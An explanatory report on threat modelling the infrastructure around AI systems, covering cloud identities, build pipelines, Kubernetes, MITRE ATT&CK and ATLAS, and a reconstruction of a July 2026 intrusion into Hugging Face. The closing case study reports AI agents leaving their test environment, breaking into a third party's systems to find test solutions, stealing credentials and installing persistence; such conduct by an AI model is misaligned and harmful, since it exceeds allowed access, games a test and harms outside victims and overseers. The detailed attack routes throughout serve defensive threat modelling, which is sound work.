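# Threat modelling the infrastructure around AI systems: cloud identity, build pipelines and lateral movement

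## What surrounds a model: cloud accounts, machine identities and build pipelines

Threat modelling means writing down what is worth protecting, who might attack it, which routes they might take, and which defences block those routes. Security engineers have long done this for banks, websites and company networks, and AI systems need it too. A model is stored as a large file of learned numbers, called weights, which a computer must load before the model can run. That computer usually belongs to a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. It depends on storage, accounts, passwords and automated systems that build and publish software, and an attacker can target any of these. Defenders can describe such attacks in the shared vocabulary of two public catalogues of attacker behaviour, MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS.

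### Identities, roles and credentials

A cloud provider checks who is making a request and whether they have permission to make it. A permission allows one kind of action on a resource, such as reading the files in a storage bucket (roughly, a folder in the cloud). People have user accounts, while programs have machine identities, most commonly service accounts. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* explains that an application logged in as a service account can access everything the account can. An intruder who controls the application gets the same access without a further break-in.

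A role is a named set of permissions. Administrators on Google Cloud grant roles to a service account, while an AWS role is itself an identity that a person or program takes on temporarily. AWS's *IAM roles* describes two documents behind each role: a permissions policy, which lists what the role may do, and a trust policy, which lists who may take it on. A mistake in the permissions policy can give a program too much power, and one in the trust policy can let the wrong party take on the role.

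A program proves its identity by presenting a credential. Some credentials are long-lived keys. AWS access keys, for instance, do not expire, so a stolen one works until somebody revokes it. Others are short-lived tokens. An AWS role session lasts twelve hours at most, and Google Cloud's short-lived credentials last a few hours or less. Whoever holds a token can usually act as its owner, so a stolen token is as easy to use as a stolen key, but only until it expires. Programs on a cloud machine typically get their token from the metadata service, a local address that supplies the machine's credentials. An intruder's program on the same machine can often do the same.

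One identity may also act as another. On Google Cloud, a user with the right permission can obtain a token for a service account and act as that account, which Google Cloud's *Service account impersonation* compares to taking on a role in AWS. On AWS, a program using one role can take on a second, but AWS then limits the session to an hour. According to Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication*, someone who can attach a service account to a machine and run code there can use that account's credentials, even without permission to create tokens for it. A user may therefore be able to do much more than the permissions listed next to their name.

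These routes leave different traces in Google Cloud's audit logs. When one identity impersonates another, most of the logs record both. When code uses an attached account or a key, the logs record only the service account, so an investigator can see that the account read a bucket, for example, but not who was running the code.

### One model, from raw data to the first answer

Suppose an insurer trains a model to sort claims on SageMaker, AWS's managed machine learning service, and builds its software with GitHub Actions, the build service of the code-hosting site GitHub. The stages below simplify the life cycle in *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine learning operations.

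| Step | Machine | Identity | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting raw data | Server gathering claims from branch offices | Role that may write to the raw-data bucket | Short-lived token, or a long-lived key if the server cannot use roles |
| Processing the data | Machines rented for one job | Processing job's role | Short-lived token |
| Training | Machines rented for one job, often with AI chips | Training job's role | Short-lived token |
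| Storing the weights | Storage bucket, with a registry of model versions | Whichever roles may read or write there | The reader's or writer's token |
| Packaging | Runner in the build pipeline | The job's own identity, plus a cloud role or user | Job token, plus a stored cloud key or a one-job cloud token |
| Serving | Machines answering staff requests | Hosting role | Short-lived token |

A data scientist starts the processing and training jobs from a notebook, an interactive page for running code on a rented machine. The notebook has its own role and passes another role to each job. In AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, one sample policy lets notebooks pass any role, as long as the receiving service is SageMaker. An intruder in a notebook with this policy could start a job that runs their own code with the permissions of any role in the account that trusts SageMaker.

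The same guide gives a sample policy that lets processing and training jobs read and write every bucket, then a narrower version that names the input and output locations. The few lines that differ determine how much damage a break-in can do. If a malicious claims file gets an attacker's code running in the processing job, the broad policy lets that code read the finished weights, which the job never needed. The narrower policy limits it to the claims data and an output folder.

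AWS also supplies a ready-made policy that limits reading and writing to buckets or files with certain words in their names, including "sagemaker". But AWS's own sample code saves training output under a path that starts with "sagemaker", so every role with this policy can read and write weights stored that way.

At the storage step, a thief can copy a model with read access alone. Brett Hawkins, who simulates attacks for clients of IBM's X-Force Red team, did this with SageMaker models in *Becoming the trainer*. With permission to write to storage as well, he replaced a stored model with one that ran his code when a machine loaded it, which some model file formats allow. The sample policy for serving omits write permission, which blocks the replacement but not the copying, since a server has to read the weights to use them.

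### Clusters, pods and nodes

The insurer might instead run its jobs on Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many machines. The programs run in containers, each with its own files and share of memory and processor time. According to Kubernetes' *Overview*, a cluster consists of a control plane, which manages it, and one or more worker machines called nodes. The control plane assigns work to nodes in units called pods, each made up of one or more containers that share a network address and storage.

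Containers on a node share an operating system, so they are less strongly separated than virtual machines. An intruder who breaks out of a container onto its node can reach the other pods there and the credentials inside them. Each pod also has an identity within the cluster, which Kubernetes, confusingly, also calls a service account. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, the software automatically places that account's credentials inside the pod unless an administrator opts out. The cluster's own policy determines what those credentials permit. Clusters also store passwords, tokens and keys for their applications, so an intruder who takes over an account that can read all of them gains far more than access to the one program it serves.

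### Build pipelines and their runners

A build pipeline (CI/CD) tests, builds and publishes software whenever its code changes. Its jobs run on a machine called the runner. To release a new version of the insurer's serving program, the runner needs credentials to upload the packaged program and to deploy it on AWS. Although the runner is temporary and few people think about it, it can change what runs in production.

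GitHub gives each job a token for the repository, or store of code, that it belongs to. The token expires when the job ends, but GitHub's *Compromised runners* warns that an automated attack can take a fraction of a second. Unless somebody has restricted the token, the attacker can use it to alter the repository, including its published releases. Passwords and cloud keys that the job uses are also exposed. Jobs also use ready-made steps, called actions, from other people's repositories, and one compromised action can access all the secrets configured for the repository that uses it, according to GitHub's *Secure use*.

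A method called OpenID Connect removes the stored cloud key. The insurer configures AWS in advance to trust a particular repository for a particular role. When a job runs, GitHub issues a signed statement naming the job's repository and workflow. AWS checks the statement and returns a token that GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes as valid for a single job, so there is no cloud key to steal between jobs. An attacker already running code inside a trusted job can still request a token, but it stays useful for less time than a stolen stored key would.

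### Lateral movement, persistence and exfiltration

Lateral movement means moving from the first compromised machine or account to others. In one of Hawkins's exercises, the attacker found a token for the code repository on a shared drive and used it to alter a training project. The training system fetched and ran the new code, as its owners had configured it to do, so the attacker gained access to a SageMaker machine without having to break into SageMaker. Settings on such machines frequently hold passwords for other systems.

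Persistence means keeping access after a restart, a password change or a partial clean-up. Some companies host their own runners and leave them switched on between jobs. An attacker who gets one job onto such a machine can install a remote-access program that keeps running after the job ends. Y-Security's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* warns of this danger and of the internal network access these machines usually have.

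Exfiltration means moving stolen data out of the victim's systems. An attacker can do this from a runner with an ordinary web request that sends the secrets to their own server. The defence is to block outbound traffic except to approved addresses, and OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described a research environment that worked this way.

### What tends to set AI infrastructure apart

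A web shop also has roles, clusters and runners, and AI infrastructure differs from it mostly in degree. AI work takes in an unusual amount of material from strangers, including scraped data, downloaded models, shared notebooks and software packages. Some model files can run code when loaded, so opening a stranger's model may amount to running their program. Models now also write untrusted code themselves. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation for any job that executes model-written code and for software that a model's output might compromise. OpenAI also cut back standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

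The jobs need broad access to data, and researchers often cannot say in advance which data they will want, so narrow permissions get in the way of their work. OpenAI conceded in 2024 that research sometimes requires exceptions to its rules, with other controls to compensate. A smaller company under deadline may well keep the broad sample policy without adding those controls.

Attackers also target this infrastructure for its computing power and the model weights it holds. AI chips are expensive to rent, and stolen computing time is useful immediately. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites ShadowRay, a campaign in which attackers seized computing resources through software with inadequate login checks. Losing weights is worse, because a company cannot take back a copied model the way it can replace a stolen key. It also cannot simply keep the weights offline, since nearly all their value comes from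 online use. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* uses this point to explain why the machines that host the weights, and the credentials for those machines, are targets.

### Attacks on the model, attacks around it, and the claim under test

The attacks so far have all bypassed the model, but a large research literature covers attacks on the model itself, which work through what it learns or how it responds. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered so that the model gets it wrong, such as a forged claim adjusted until the insurer's model classifies it as genuine. In extraction by queries, the attacker asks the model many questions and trains an imitation on the answers. Prompt injection uses text, typed by the attacker or planted in a document the model reads, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The standard taxonomy of these attacks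 comes from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. *AI Security Overview*, from the security project OWASP, makes much the same distinction. It separates threats through a model's input from conventional threats at runtime, and groups threats during development separately.

Attacks on a model and attacks on its infrastructure overlap. An attacker can poison a model by slipping bad examples into public data or by using a stolen storage credential, and the damage to the model is the same. Stolen weights also help with attacks on the model, since many input attacks become much easier once the attacker has access to the model's internals, according to OWASP's *Input threats*. An attack on the model can also lead to the infrastructure. If a model can run commands in a build pipeline, a successful prompt injection may be the first step towards the pipeline's secrets. It therefore makes more sense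 to classify each step of an attack than the attack as a whole.

The claim under test is that attackers commonly find it easier to get what they want through identities, permissions and pipelines than through the model's behaviour. A case supports the claim if the attack would have worked just the same with ordinary software in the model's place, and an ordinary measure such as a narrower role or a revoked key would have stopped it. Merely involving infrastructure is not enough, since every model runs on computers and every theft of weights touches storage. A case counts against the claim if the attack depended on the model misreading an input or following a planted instruction, and it counts more heavily if the permissions around the model were tight. A case can also count both ways, if the model was the way in but an over-powerful credential made the loss large.

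Hawkins's exercises support the claim only modestly. All of them rely on valid credentials, so they show how far an attacker with a stolen identity can get inside a training environment, but not how hard the credentials were to steal or how this route compares with an attack through the model. Real intrusions are better evidence, though "often" is a claim about frequency, and a handful of published cases can support it only if they resemble the unpublished ones.

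## How MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS describe an attack, with a worked threat model

ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge) is a free public catalogue of attackers' methods, with advice on detecting and stopping them. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, started it in 2013 and describes it as based on real-world observations (MITRE, 2026). MITRE's newer catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems. A security team can build a threat model from the steps these catalogues describe, but neither is a threat model by itself.

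### Tactics, techniques and platforms

A tactic is the attacker's goal at one step of an attack, and a technique is a way to achieve it. For example, stealing credentials is a tactic, and requesting them from a cloud machine's metadata service is one way to do it. Many techniques have narrower versions called sub-techniques. The current ATT&CK release, v20, dates from 13 October 2026. Its Enterprise matrix, which covers company networks and clouds, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Separate matrices cover mobile phones and industrial control systems.

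The table gives shortened versions of MITRE's definitions of the 15 tactics, with invented examples involving the insurer that trains a model to sort claims.

| Tactic | The attacker's aim | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | Read the insurer's public code |
| Resource Development | Set up tools and accounts | Register a web address that resembles a supplier's |
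| Initial Access | Get in | Log in with a leaked cloud key |
| Execution | Run malicious code | Start a processing job with their own program |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold | Add a second key to a service account |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain stronger permissions | Give a new job a more powerful role |
| Stealth | Look like normal activity | Name the job after the nightly one |
| Defense Impairment | Break security tools | Switch off the audit log |
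| Credential Access | Steal logins | Take a token from the metadata service |
| Discovery | Learn the environment | List the buckets and roles |
| Lateral Movement | Move to other systems | Use the token on the training system |
| Collection | Gather the wanted data | Copy the weights into one folder |
| Command and Control | Direct the compromised machines | Send orders through an ordinary website |
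| Exfiltration | Take the data out | Copy the folder to an outside account |
| Impact | Alter, interrupt or destroy | Delete the training data |

Real attacks skip some tactics and return to others. One technique can also serve several tactics. For example, a stolen cloud account may let an attacker get in, stay in and gain stronger permissions.

Older incident reports mention a tactic called Defense Evasion, which MITRE split into Stealth and Defense Impairment in v19, released on 28 April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). An intruder who uses a stolen token only for requests its owner often makes is practising Stealth. Switching off the audit log is Defense Impairment, which covers only direct interference with defensive systems. Defenders have to look for the two differently, because a stealthy intruder leaves a complete log in which every line looks ordinary, while a log that goes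 silent is a warning if something beyond the intruder's control is checking for it.

The split has also made work for defenders. According to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, the company's monitoring software flags any customer rule still filed under the old tactic. The first sentence of MITRE's own *Valid Accounts* page (2020) still uses the old name, Defense Evasion, although MITRE edited the page two weeks after the split.

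Every technique lists the platforms it applies to, and readers can filter the Enterprise matrix by platform, such as rented cloud infrastructure or containers. A company that runs AI systems needs to select several. For example, MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025) covers attacks on build pipelines, but its only listed platform is software as a service, presumably because outside companies such as GitHub run many build systems. A team that filters only for rented cloud infrastructure won't see it.

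Each entry also lists mitigations. The Enterprise matrix has only 44, so they are broad headings, and the useful advice is in the note beneath each one. For example, "User Account Management" appears under four of the techniques described below. It means removing unneeded accounts for the cloud accounts technique, and limiting pipeline permissions to what a build requires for the build pipeline technique. For adding credentials, it means preventing low-privileged users from creating keys, and for data theft, limiting what each account may do.

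In October 2025, MITRE replaced the short detection notes in ATT&CK with detection strategies, each made up of analytics for particular platforms (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025, on v18). The strategy for stolen tokens has five analytics. One looks for requests for temporary AWS or Google Cloud tokens that don't fit an account's usual behaviour, and MITRE's *Behavioral Detection Strategy for Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2025) lists the AWS log events to collect. Defenders choose some of the settings themselves, including the distance between where a token was created and where it was used that should trigger an alert. An insurer whose staff travel would set that distance differently from one whose training jobs all run in a single data centre.

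### Techniques an intruder would use around a model

The simplest way for attackers to get in is to log in, using passwords they have guessed or tricked people into revealing, or keys that developers have left in public code. MITRE says the extortion group ShinyHunters used keys found in public code to get into a victim's AWS environment. MITRE's entry on this technique also covers machine identities. An intruder on an Azure machine with its own identity can request that identity's tokens and use them to move through the cloud. A second login factor is one of MITRE's main defences for cloud accounts, but it does little to protect machine identities, because a program can't approve a prompt on a phone. For machines, it matters more to limit permissions, replace keys regularly and have an alert for when an account starts using services it has never used before.

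Other attackers tamper with software before the victim receives it. MITRE calls this supply chain compromise. It can happen in the development tools, the source code, an open-source dependency or the update mechanism, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise*, from a MITRE research group with industry partners. Poisoned pipeline execution is a related technique in which the attacker gets malicious code into a build. MITRE describes three forms:

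- An attacker who can edit the repository changes the file that sets out the pipeline's steps.
- The attacker leaves that file alone and alters a script or test that the pipeline runs.
- An attacker with no access to the repository proposes a change from their own copy of the code, and a badly configured pipeline runs the proposed code where it can read secrets.

The last form needs no stolen credential. MITRE advises projects to avoid running unreviewed code in a pipeline or, if they must, to run it on isolated machines that hold no secrets. If the attacker succeeds and the pipeline publishes the result, everyone who installs it suffers a supply chain compromise.

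Once an intruder can run code on a cloud machine, the metadata service is an obvious next target. Attackers can also reach it from outside through server-side request forgery, in which they get a public-facing program to make a web request for them. If that program runs on a cloud machine and passes back the response, the attacker receives the machine's credentials without logging in. MITRE records that the criminal group TeamTNT has queried the AWS version of the service for credentials. Defenders can turn the service off where nothing needs it, disable its older, less secure versions, and use a firewall on the machine to limit which programs can contact it.

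A stolen token then lets the attacker skip the login. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* explains that this bypasses a second login factor and that changing the password may not help. On AWS, an attacker with a user's keys may be able to create a separate session that has the same permissions and keeps working after the company deactivates the keys. An attacker can also abuse impersonation on AWS and Google Cloud, and in the worst misconfiguration every user is allowed to request a token for the impersonated account. MITRE recommends disabling this ability where possible, restricting tokens to the networks where the company expects them, and tying each token to a secret on one device so that a copied token is useless elsewhere. It also says misuse is hard to spot because the requests can match a legitimate workflow.

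Account manipulation gives intruders credentials of their own. MITRE's *Account Manipulation* describes the cloud version as adding a key or password to an existing account. The added key can keep working even if the owner finds and revokes the stolen one. Intruders can also add a login key to the cloud machines themselves, and then they no longer need the compromised cloud account. They can also gain permissions by adding credentials. In Microsoft's identity system, someone with the Application Administrator role can add credentials to an application's identity, log in as the application and use its permissions, which may exceed their own. A clean-up therefore has to cover every credential created since the break-in.

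Finally, the attacker has to get the data out. MITRE's *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019) describes attackers who copy data to an account they control at the same cloud provider. In some incidents, they backed up whole cloud machines and moved the backups. Copying between accounts is a convenient way to steal weights already in cloud storage. The data can travel over the provider's internal network and blend in with normal traffic, so monitoring for large transfers to the internet may miss it and blocking outbound internet traffic may not stop it. The company also needs rules on which outside accounts may receive its data, and an alert when somebody shares a bucket or a backup.

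### ATLAS: the same method applied to AI

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft, MITRE and several other organisations published in October 2020. MITRE expanded it the next year and renamed it the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. It keeps ATT&CK's layout of tactics and techniques and reuses many of the entries. The ATLAS version of the stolen-token technique, *Application Access Token*, follows ATT&CK's wording closely and adds AI services to the list of resources a token can give access to.

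ATLAS adds two tactics, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. The first covers gaining any access to a model, even just the ability to send it questions. The second covers preparing an attack on a particular model, such as by training a copy to practise on. ATLAS also has techniques for poisoning training data, crafting misleading inputs and injecting prompts. Because it includes many conventional techniques too, an incident can be listed in ATLAS even if the attackers gained nothing by manipulating a model.

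The boundary between the two catalogues is also shifting. MITRE reports that ATT&CK v20 added techniques that target or use AI, along with a page on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

In October 2025, ATLAS v5.0.0 contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The numbers have changed quickly since then. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, counts 84 techniques in the November release. In May 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) announced that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases.

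Version 5.0.0 also introduced a maturity grade for each technique, and readers of the website can now filter by it. MITRE defines three grades:

- Feasible: it has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

The grades help a small security team decide what to deal with first. They don't measure how often attackers use a technique, because one incident is enough for the top grade. A technique may also stay at "demonstrated" because its victims never noticed the attack or never told anyone about it.

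Much of the recent growth concerns agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks with some independence. One of the 2025 additions is AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which the attacker plants text that the agent will read later, either in a single conversation or in its long-term memory, where it may affect many future tasks. Another is Modify AI Agent Configuration, in which the attacker gains persistence by changing the agent's settings, since the change outlasts the session. Vectra AI mentions further additions in February 2026.

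A third addition, AI Service API, covers attacks that use an AI service without tricking its model. Zenity, a security company that contributed to the entry, describes attackers who use AI services as part of the victim's existing infrastructure so that their activity blends in. The accompanying case study is SesameOp, malware that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants service. Any web service that stored and returned messages could have relayed those commands, but traffic to OpenAI looks unremarkable at a company whose staff use it all day.

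### A worked threat model

A threat model has to join such steps together for one system, and a graph is a convenient way to do it. Suppose the insurer runs its jobs on Kubernetes and wants to protect its weights. The security team worries that an attack could start at the data worker, a program that opens claims files from outside, or at the build runner, which executes code from many authors.

In the graph, each point is a machine, an identity or something in storage. A link from one point to the next means that whoever controls the first can take over or read the second, using permissions the insurer has already granted. The reach of a starting point is the number of further points an intruder can get to from there by following links. The team finds these two routes:

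- data worker → node role → training account → weights
- build runner → registry → serving account → weights

The node role is the cloud identity of the machine that runs the data worker. The training and serving accounts are the identities of the jobs that train the model and use it to answer requests. The registry stores the packaged serving program. Each starting point has a reach of three.

Each row of the table covers one link. The last column shows what an attacker could still reach from the same starting point if the insurer cut only that link.

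| Link | How an intruder crosses it | ATT&CK technique | What would cut it | Reach left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data worker → node role | Asks the metadata service for the node's credentials | Cloud Instance Metadata API | Block the worker from the service | 0 |
| Node role → training account | Requests a token for the training account | Application Access Token | Remove the permission to request it | 1 |
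| Training account → weights | Reads the storage bucket | Valid Accounts: Cloud Accounts | Let training jobs write weights but not read them | 2 |
| Build runner → registry | Uploads an altered serving program | Poisoned Pipeline Execution | Move uploads to a separate job that needs a person's approval | 0 |
| Registry → serving account | Waits for the serving machines to run the altered program | Supply Chain Compromise | Run only versions approved outside the pipeline | 1 |
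| Serving account → weights | Reads the weights as the real program does | Valid Accounts: Cloud Accounts | Nothing, if the model is to keep working | 2 |

If the team removes the node role's permission to request tokens for the training account, an intruder in the data worker can still get the node role but nothing further, so the data worker's reach falls from three to one. The build runner's reach is still three, and an intruder there can still get to the weights. Because the two routes share no link, protecting the weights from both starting points takes two cuts, one on each route.

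This is an example of Menger's theorem in graph theory, by which the smallest number of links that must be removed to separate a start from a target equals the largest number of routes between them that share no links. The theorem also applies to two starting points if we imagine one attacker who can begin at either. In a real cloud account with thousands of permissions, a program can calculate this number.

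The theorem gives the number of cuts but not the best places for them. Cutting the first link on the data worker's route leaves an attacker with the least reach, but the worker may have a legitimate use for the node's credentials. Cutting the third stops a training job from reloading partly trained weights after a crash. Cutting the second would probably cause the least disruption, since a node seldom has reason to act as the training account. On the other route, requiring approval outside the pipeline is a nuisance for developers. A digital signature would be less trouble, but it can't replace that approval if the pipeline does the signing. MITRE's *TeamPCP* (2026), on a criminal group that attacks build pipelines, records malicious packages that carried a project's genuine signature because the group had taken over the release process.

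A new permission can open another path to the weights. Suppose the team makes both middle cuts, leaving each starting point with a reach of one. A developer later lets the build runner start training jobs, which adds a link from the runner to the training account, and that account can read the weights. The runner's reach returns to three: the registry, the training account and the weights. Two cuts can still protect the weights, but one must now be the link from the training account to the weights. Alternatively, the team can keep the original two cuts and remove the new link. The insurer therefore has to redo the calculation whenever permissions change.

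Prompt injection can also add a link. Suppose the insurer adds an AI agent to its build pipeline to sort bug reports from the public, and the agent can run commands. If it obeys instructions in a stranger's report, the graph gains a link from the stranger to the build runner, which gives the stranger a reach of four. The later links work as before, and so do the cuts.

Some graphs have chokepoints, steps that many routes share, so blocking one closes every route through it. The insurer's graph has none between the starting points and the weights, but both thieves would still have to get the file out, and a rule against copying data to outside accounts would hinder either of them. Chokepoints are also worth looking for when the routes run through an agent. Sundar (2026), of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes such an investigation by MITRE of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that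 people run on their own computers with access to their files and accounts.

### What the frameworks leave out

ATT&CK and ATLAS mostly record what somebody has already done and reported. MITRE states that its pages on attacker groups cover only behaviour reported in public sources. New methods can also take a long time to be added. MITRE created its entry on poisoned pipelines in May 2025, but the entry's references include an August 2021 warning about one form of the attack. A company that planned its defences from ATT&CK alone would have lacked that entry for nearly four years.

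Neither catalogue gives likelihoods, and the number of examples under a technique is not a reliable measure of how common it is. The entry on cloud accounts lists 21 groups, campaigns and tools, while the one on transfers to another cloud account lists three. That doesn't make the first technique seven times as common, especially since MITRE points out that defenders may not be watching for the second. Two of those three examples also don't fit the entry's own definition of a transfer within the same service, because they involve uploads to Mega, a separate file-storage company.

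The number of techniques in an attack is a poor guide to its danger. Anthropic compared attackers who had misused its models and gave the maximum risk score of 100 to an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025. The campaign used about as many techniques as attackers with medium scores. It stood out because the attackers had built software that let an AI agent carry out successive stages with little help, which a list of techniques doesn't capture.

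Lists also lose the order of events. MITRE's page on TeamPCP arranges the group's techniques alphabetically, so a reader can't tell which theft made which later step possible. Attack Flow, a tool from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, partly solves this by turning evidence from an incident into connected steps. Another of the Center's *Blog Posts* discusses heatmaps, the coloured charts on which companies mark the techniques they can detect. A square can be green even though the company catches only one version of a technique. For example, an insurer with just one of the five analytics for stolen tokens might colour that square green.

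For a company with an AI system, the biggest gap in the catalogues is that they can't show which permissions the company has granted. ATT&CK explains that an attacker may request a token for another account. A few lines in the insurer's policies determine whether its node role can request one for the training account, and therefore whether the data worker's reach is three or one.

STRIDE, a method two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, starts from the company's own design. The team draws the system and asks, for each part, whether someone could pretend to be someone else (spoofing), alter data (tampering), deny having done something (repudiation), read what they shouldn't (information disclosure), stop the service (denial of service) or gain extra permissions (elevation of privilege). Asking about tampering at the registry would bring up the altered serving program even if no attacker had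 ever tried it. ATT&CK gives more detail than STRIDE on how attackers do these things and which log would show it. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, has found ATLAS similarly useful in threat modelling. It says that teams without a shared vocabulary tend to overlook security risks or treat them as a formality (Thoughtworks, 2026).

Of these methods, only attack graphs such as the insurer's show how far an intruder could get from a given machine. They need complete, current data about permissions, which is hard to collect when a cloud account, a cluster and a build service each keep their own records. They also miss any link that nobody granted on purpose. If a software flaw lets an intruder break out of the data worker's container, the intruder may find the training account's token in another program on the same node, even though the insurer has removed the node role's permission to request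 it.

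## Hugging Face, July 2026: from a data-processing worker to control of the clusters

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, through the software that opens its users' uploads. Within 13 hours of first running their own code there, they had administrator rights in its Kubernetes clusters. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks. They had left their test environment, reached the internet and targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the test's solutions.

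The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July, before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI. A full reconstruction, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July and covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Its animated replay, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. Most of these actions led nowhere, according to extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Two summaries describe the successful ones in detail: noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) and trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, which AI models drafted and a person reviewed.

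OpenAI has since published its own report, which covers the attackers' side. The two companies' accounts mostly agree but differ on a few points that matter for defence, including the number of agents. Hugging Face describes a single agent, while OpenAI describes many, which passed credentials and tools to one another through an improvised message board. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation by Swarm traces, puts the number at 700.

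### A dataset that exposed the worker's own files

Hugging Face shows previews of the datasets that users upload. To make a preview, a worker (here, a program running in a Kubernetes pod) opens the uploaded file and returns its first rows. Like the insurer's data worker, it routinely opens files from strangers.

The agents needed accounts to upload anything. According to OpenAI, one of them found 14 user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face on 10 July and checked that the accounts could write to the platform. The tokens gave the agents ordinary user rights but no access to Hugging Face's internal systems.

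They got that access through a flaw in how the workers loaded data. HDF5, a common format for scientific data, lets a file keep part of its contents in another file. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that gave a path on the worker's disk as the location of its contents. Hugging Face limited the web addresses from which a dataset could load data, but noze explains that the limit did not cover local paths. The worker therefore read its own settings and, three minutes after the upload, returned them as if they were rows of data. By 05:04, working credentials for Hugging Face and its cloud storage were on the message board. The agents had not yet run any code on Hugging Face's machines.

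A second flaw let them do that. A dataset's description could contain a template, which is text with blanks for the software to fill in, and the loader evaluated expressions in the template without restricting what they did. An agent wrote an expression that ran the agent's own program. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production workers.

Both datasets carried attacks on the program that opened them. The attacks did not require a model to learn from the data, so neither was model poisoning in the ATLAS sense.

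The agents' program checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded its results to the same place. An allowlist for outbound traffic would probably have allowed this, because a dataset worker has to reach Hugging Face. The agents also sent messages through pastebins and other public services. An allowlist could have blocked those messages, but a filter based on site reputation would have let them through.

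### From the worker to its node

The worker's pod ran on a node with its own AWS role, and the pod could reach the metadata service. The agents' program got the role's temporary credentials from that service. AWS's managed version of Kubernetes accepts AWS credentials as proof of identity, so the agents could log in to the cluster as the node. *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2023) had described this route three years earlier, including the privileged pod that came later in this attack.

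The node's identity alone gave little access. OpenAI reports that a GPT-5.6 agent logged in as a node and could read the entries for that node and its pod, but Kubernetes denied the agent's requests for wider listings and for the cluster's secrets.

Other agents got further by using the node's identity to obtain a different one. A node has to supply its pods with tokens for their service accounts, so Kubernetes lets it request them through a documented function called TokenRequest. The agents requested tokens for the accounts of the storage driver, the software that attaches disks to pods. trackr.live reports that these tokens were valid for 24 hours. The agents then used another standard function to list the accounts' permissions and found that the accounts could create pods anywhere in the cluster.

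With that right, an agent created a privileged pod, which Kubernetes does not isolate from its node in the usual way, and gave it access to the node's whole file system. This gave the agent root access, meaning full control of the machine. According to noze, this happened at 19:53 UTC on 11 July. The agents then installed self-restarting programs on eleven nodes, so deleting the pods would not have removed the intruders.

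OpenAI instead describes an agent entering a privileged program already running on the node, and confirms root access on "at least one" node. Both accounts may be right, since the agents worked in parallel on many machines. But a defender needs to know which happened, because a rule that refuses new privileged pods doesn't stop an agent from entering an existing one.

### One account for several clusters

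The cluster's secrets included one object that held 136 keys. Two of the credentials the agents took from the secrets gave access to systems outside the cluster. One was a key to Hugging Face's private network, labelled for automated build jobs. The agents used it to enrol a compromised node and later an outside machine, from which they reached 181 devices, according to noze.

The other credential belonged to a connector, an internal service that Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. Several clusters shared the connector's account, and that account was in system:masters, a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. noze attributes this to a mistake in setting up the account. According to Hugging Face, an agent held administrator rights in two clusters within one second.

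The one-second figure reflects the access the credential gave more than the attacker's ability. As trackr.live remarks, a person with the same credential would have got equally far within hours. The agents' speed mattered because it left defenders less time to respond.

OpenAI gives a lower count. It confirms administrator-equivalent rights in one cluster, where the agent made a read-only inventory, and a privileged pod in another. The pod would normally give an attacker control of its node, but not necessarily of the whole cluster. OpenAI also reports that the connector listed about 54 clusters and other destinations, so the account's potential reach was much larger than either company's count.

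### Why a stolen signing key is worse than a stolen token

The agents also found a signing key among the secrets. Hugging Face's services recognised callers by identity tokens. Each token contained its owner's identity, the service it was for, its expiry time and a digital signature. The issuing service signed each token with a private key, and the other services checked the signature with the matching public key.

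A thief with a stolen token can act as one identity until the token expires, but a thief with the private key can forge tokens for any identity, for use with any service that trusts the key, and replace them when they expire. The issuer has no record of forged tokens, so investigators will not find them in its log. On 12 July, an agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account.

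A service may still reject a token with a valid signature, for example because it checks the caller's permissions separately. trackr.live points out that Hugging Face established only that the forged tokens worked on the services the agents tried.

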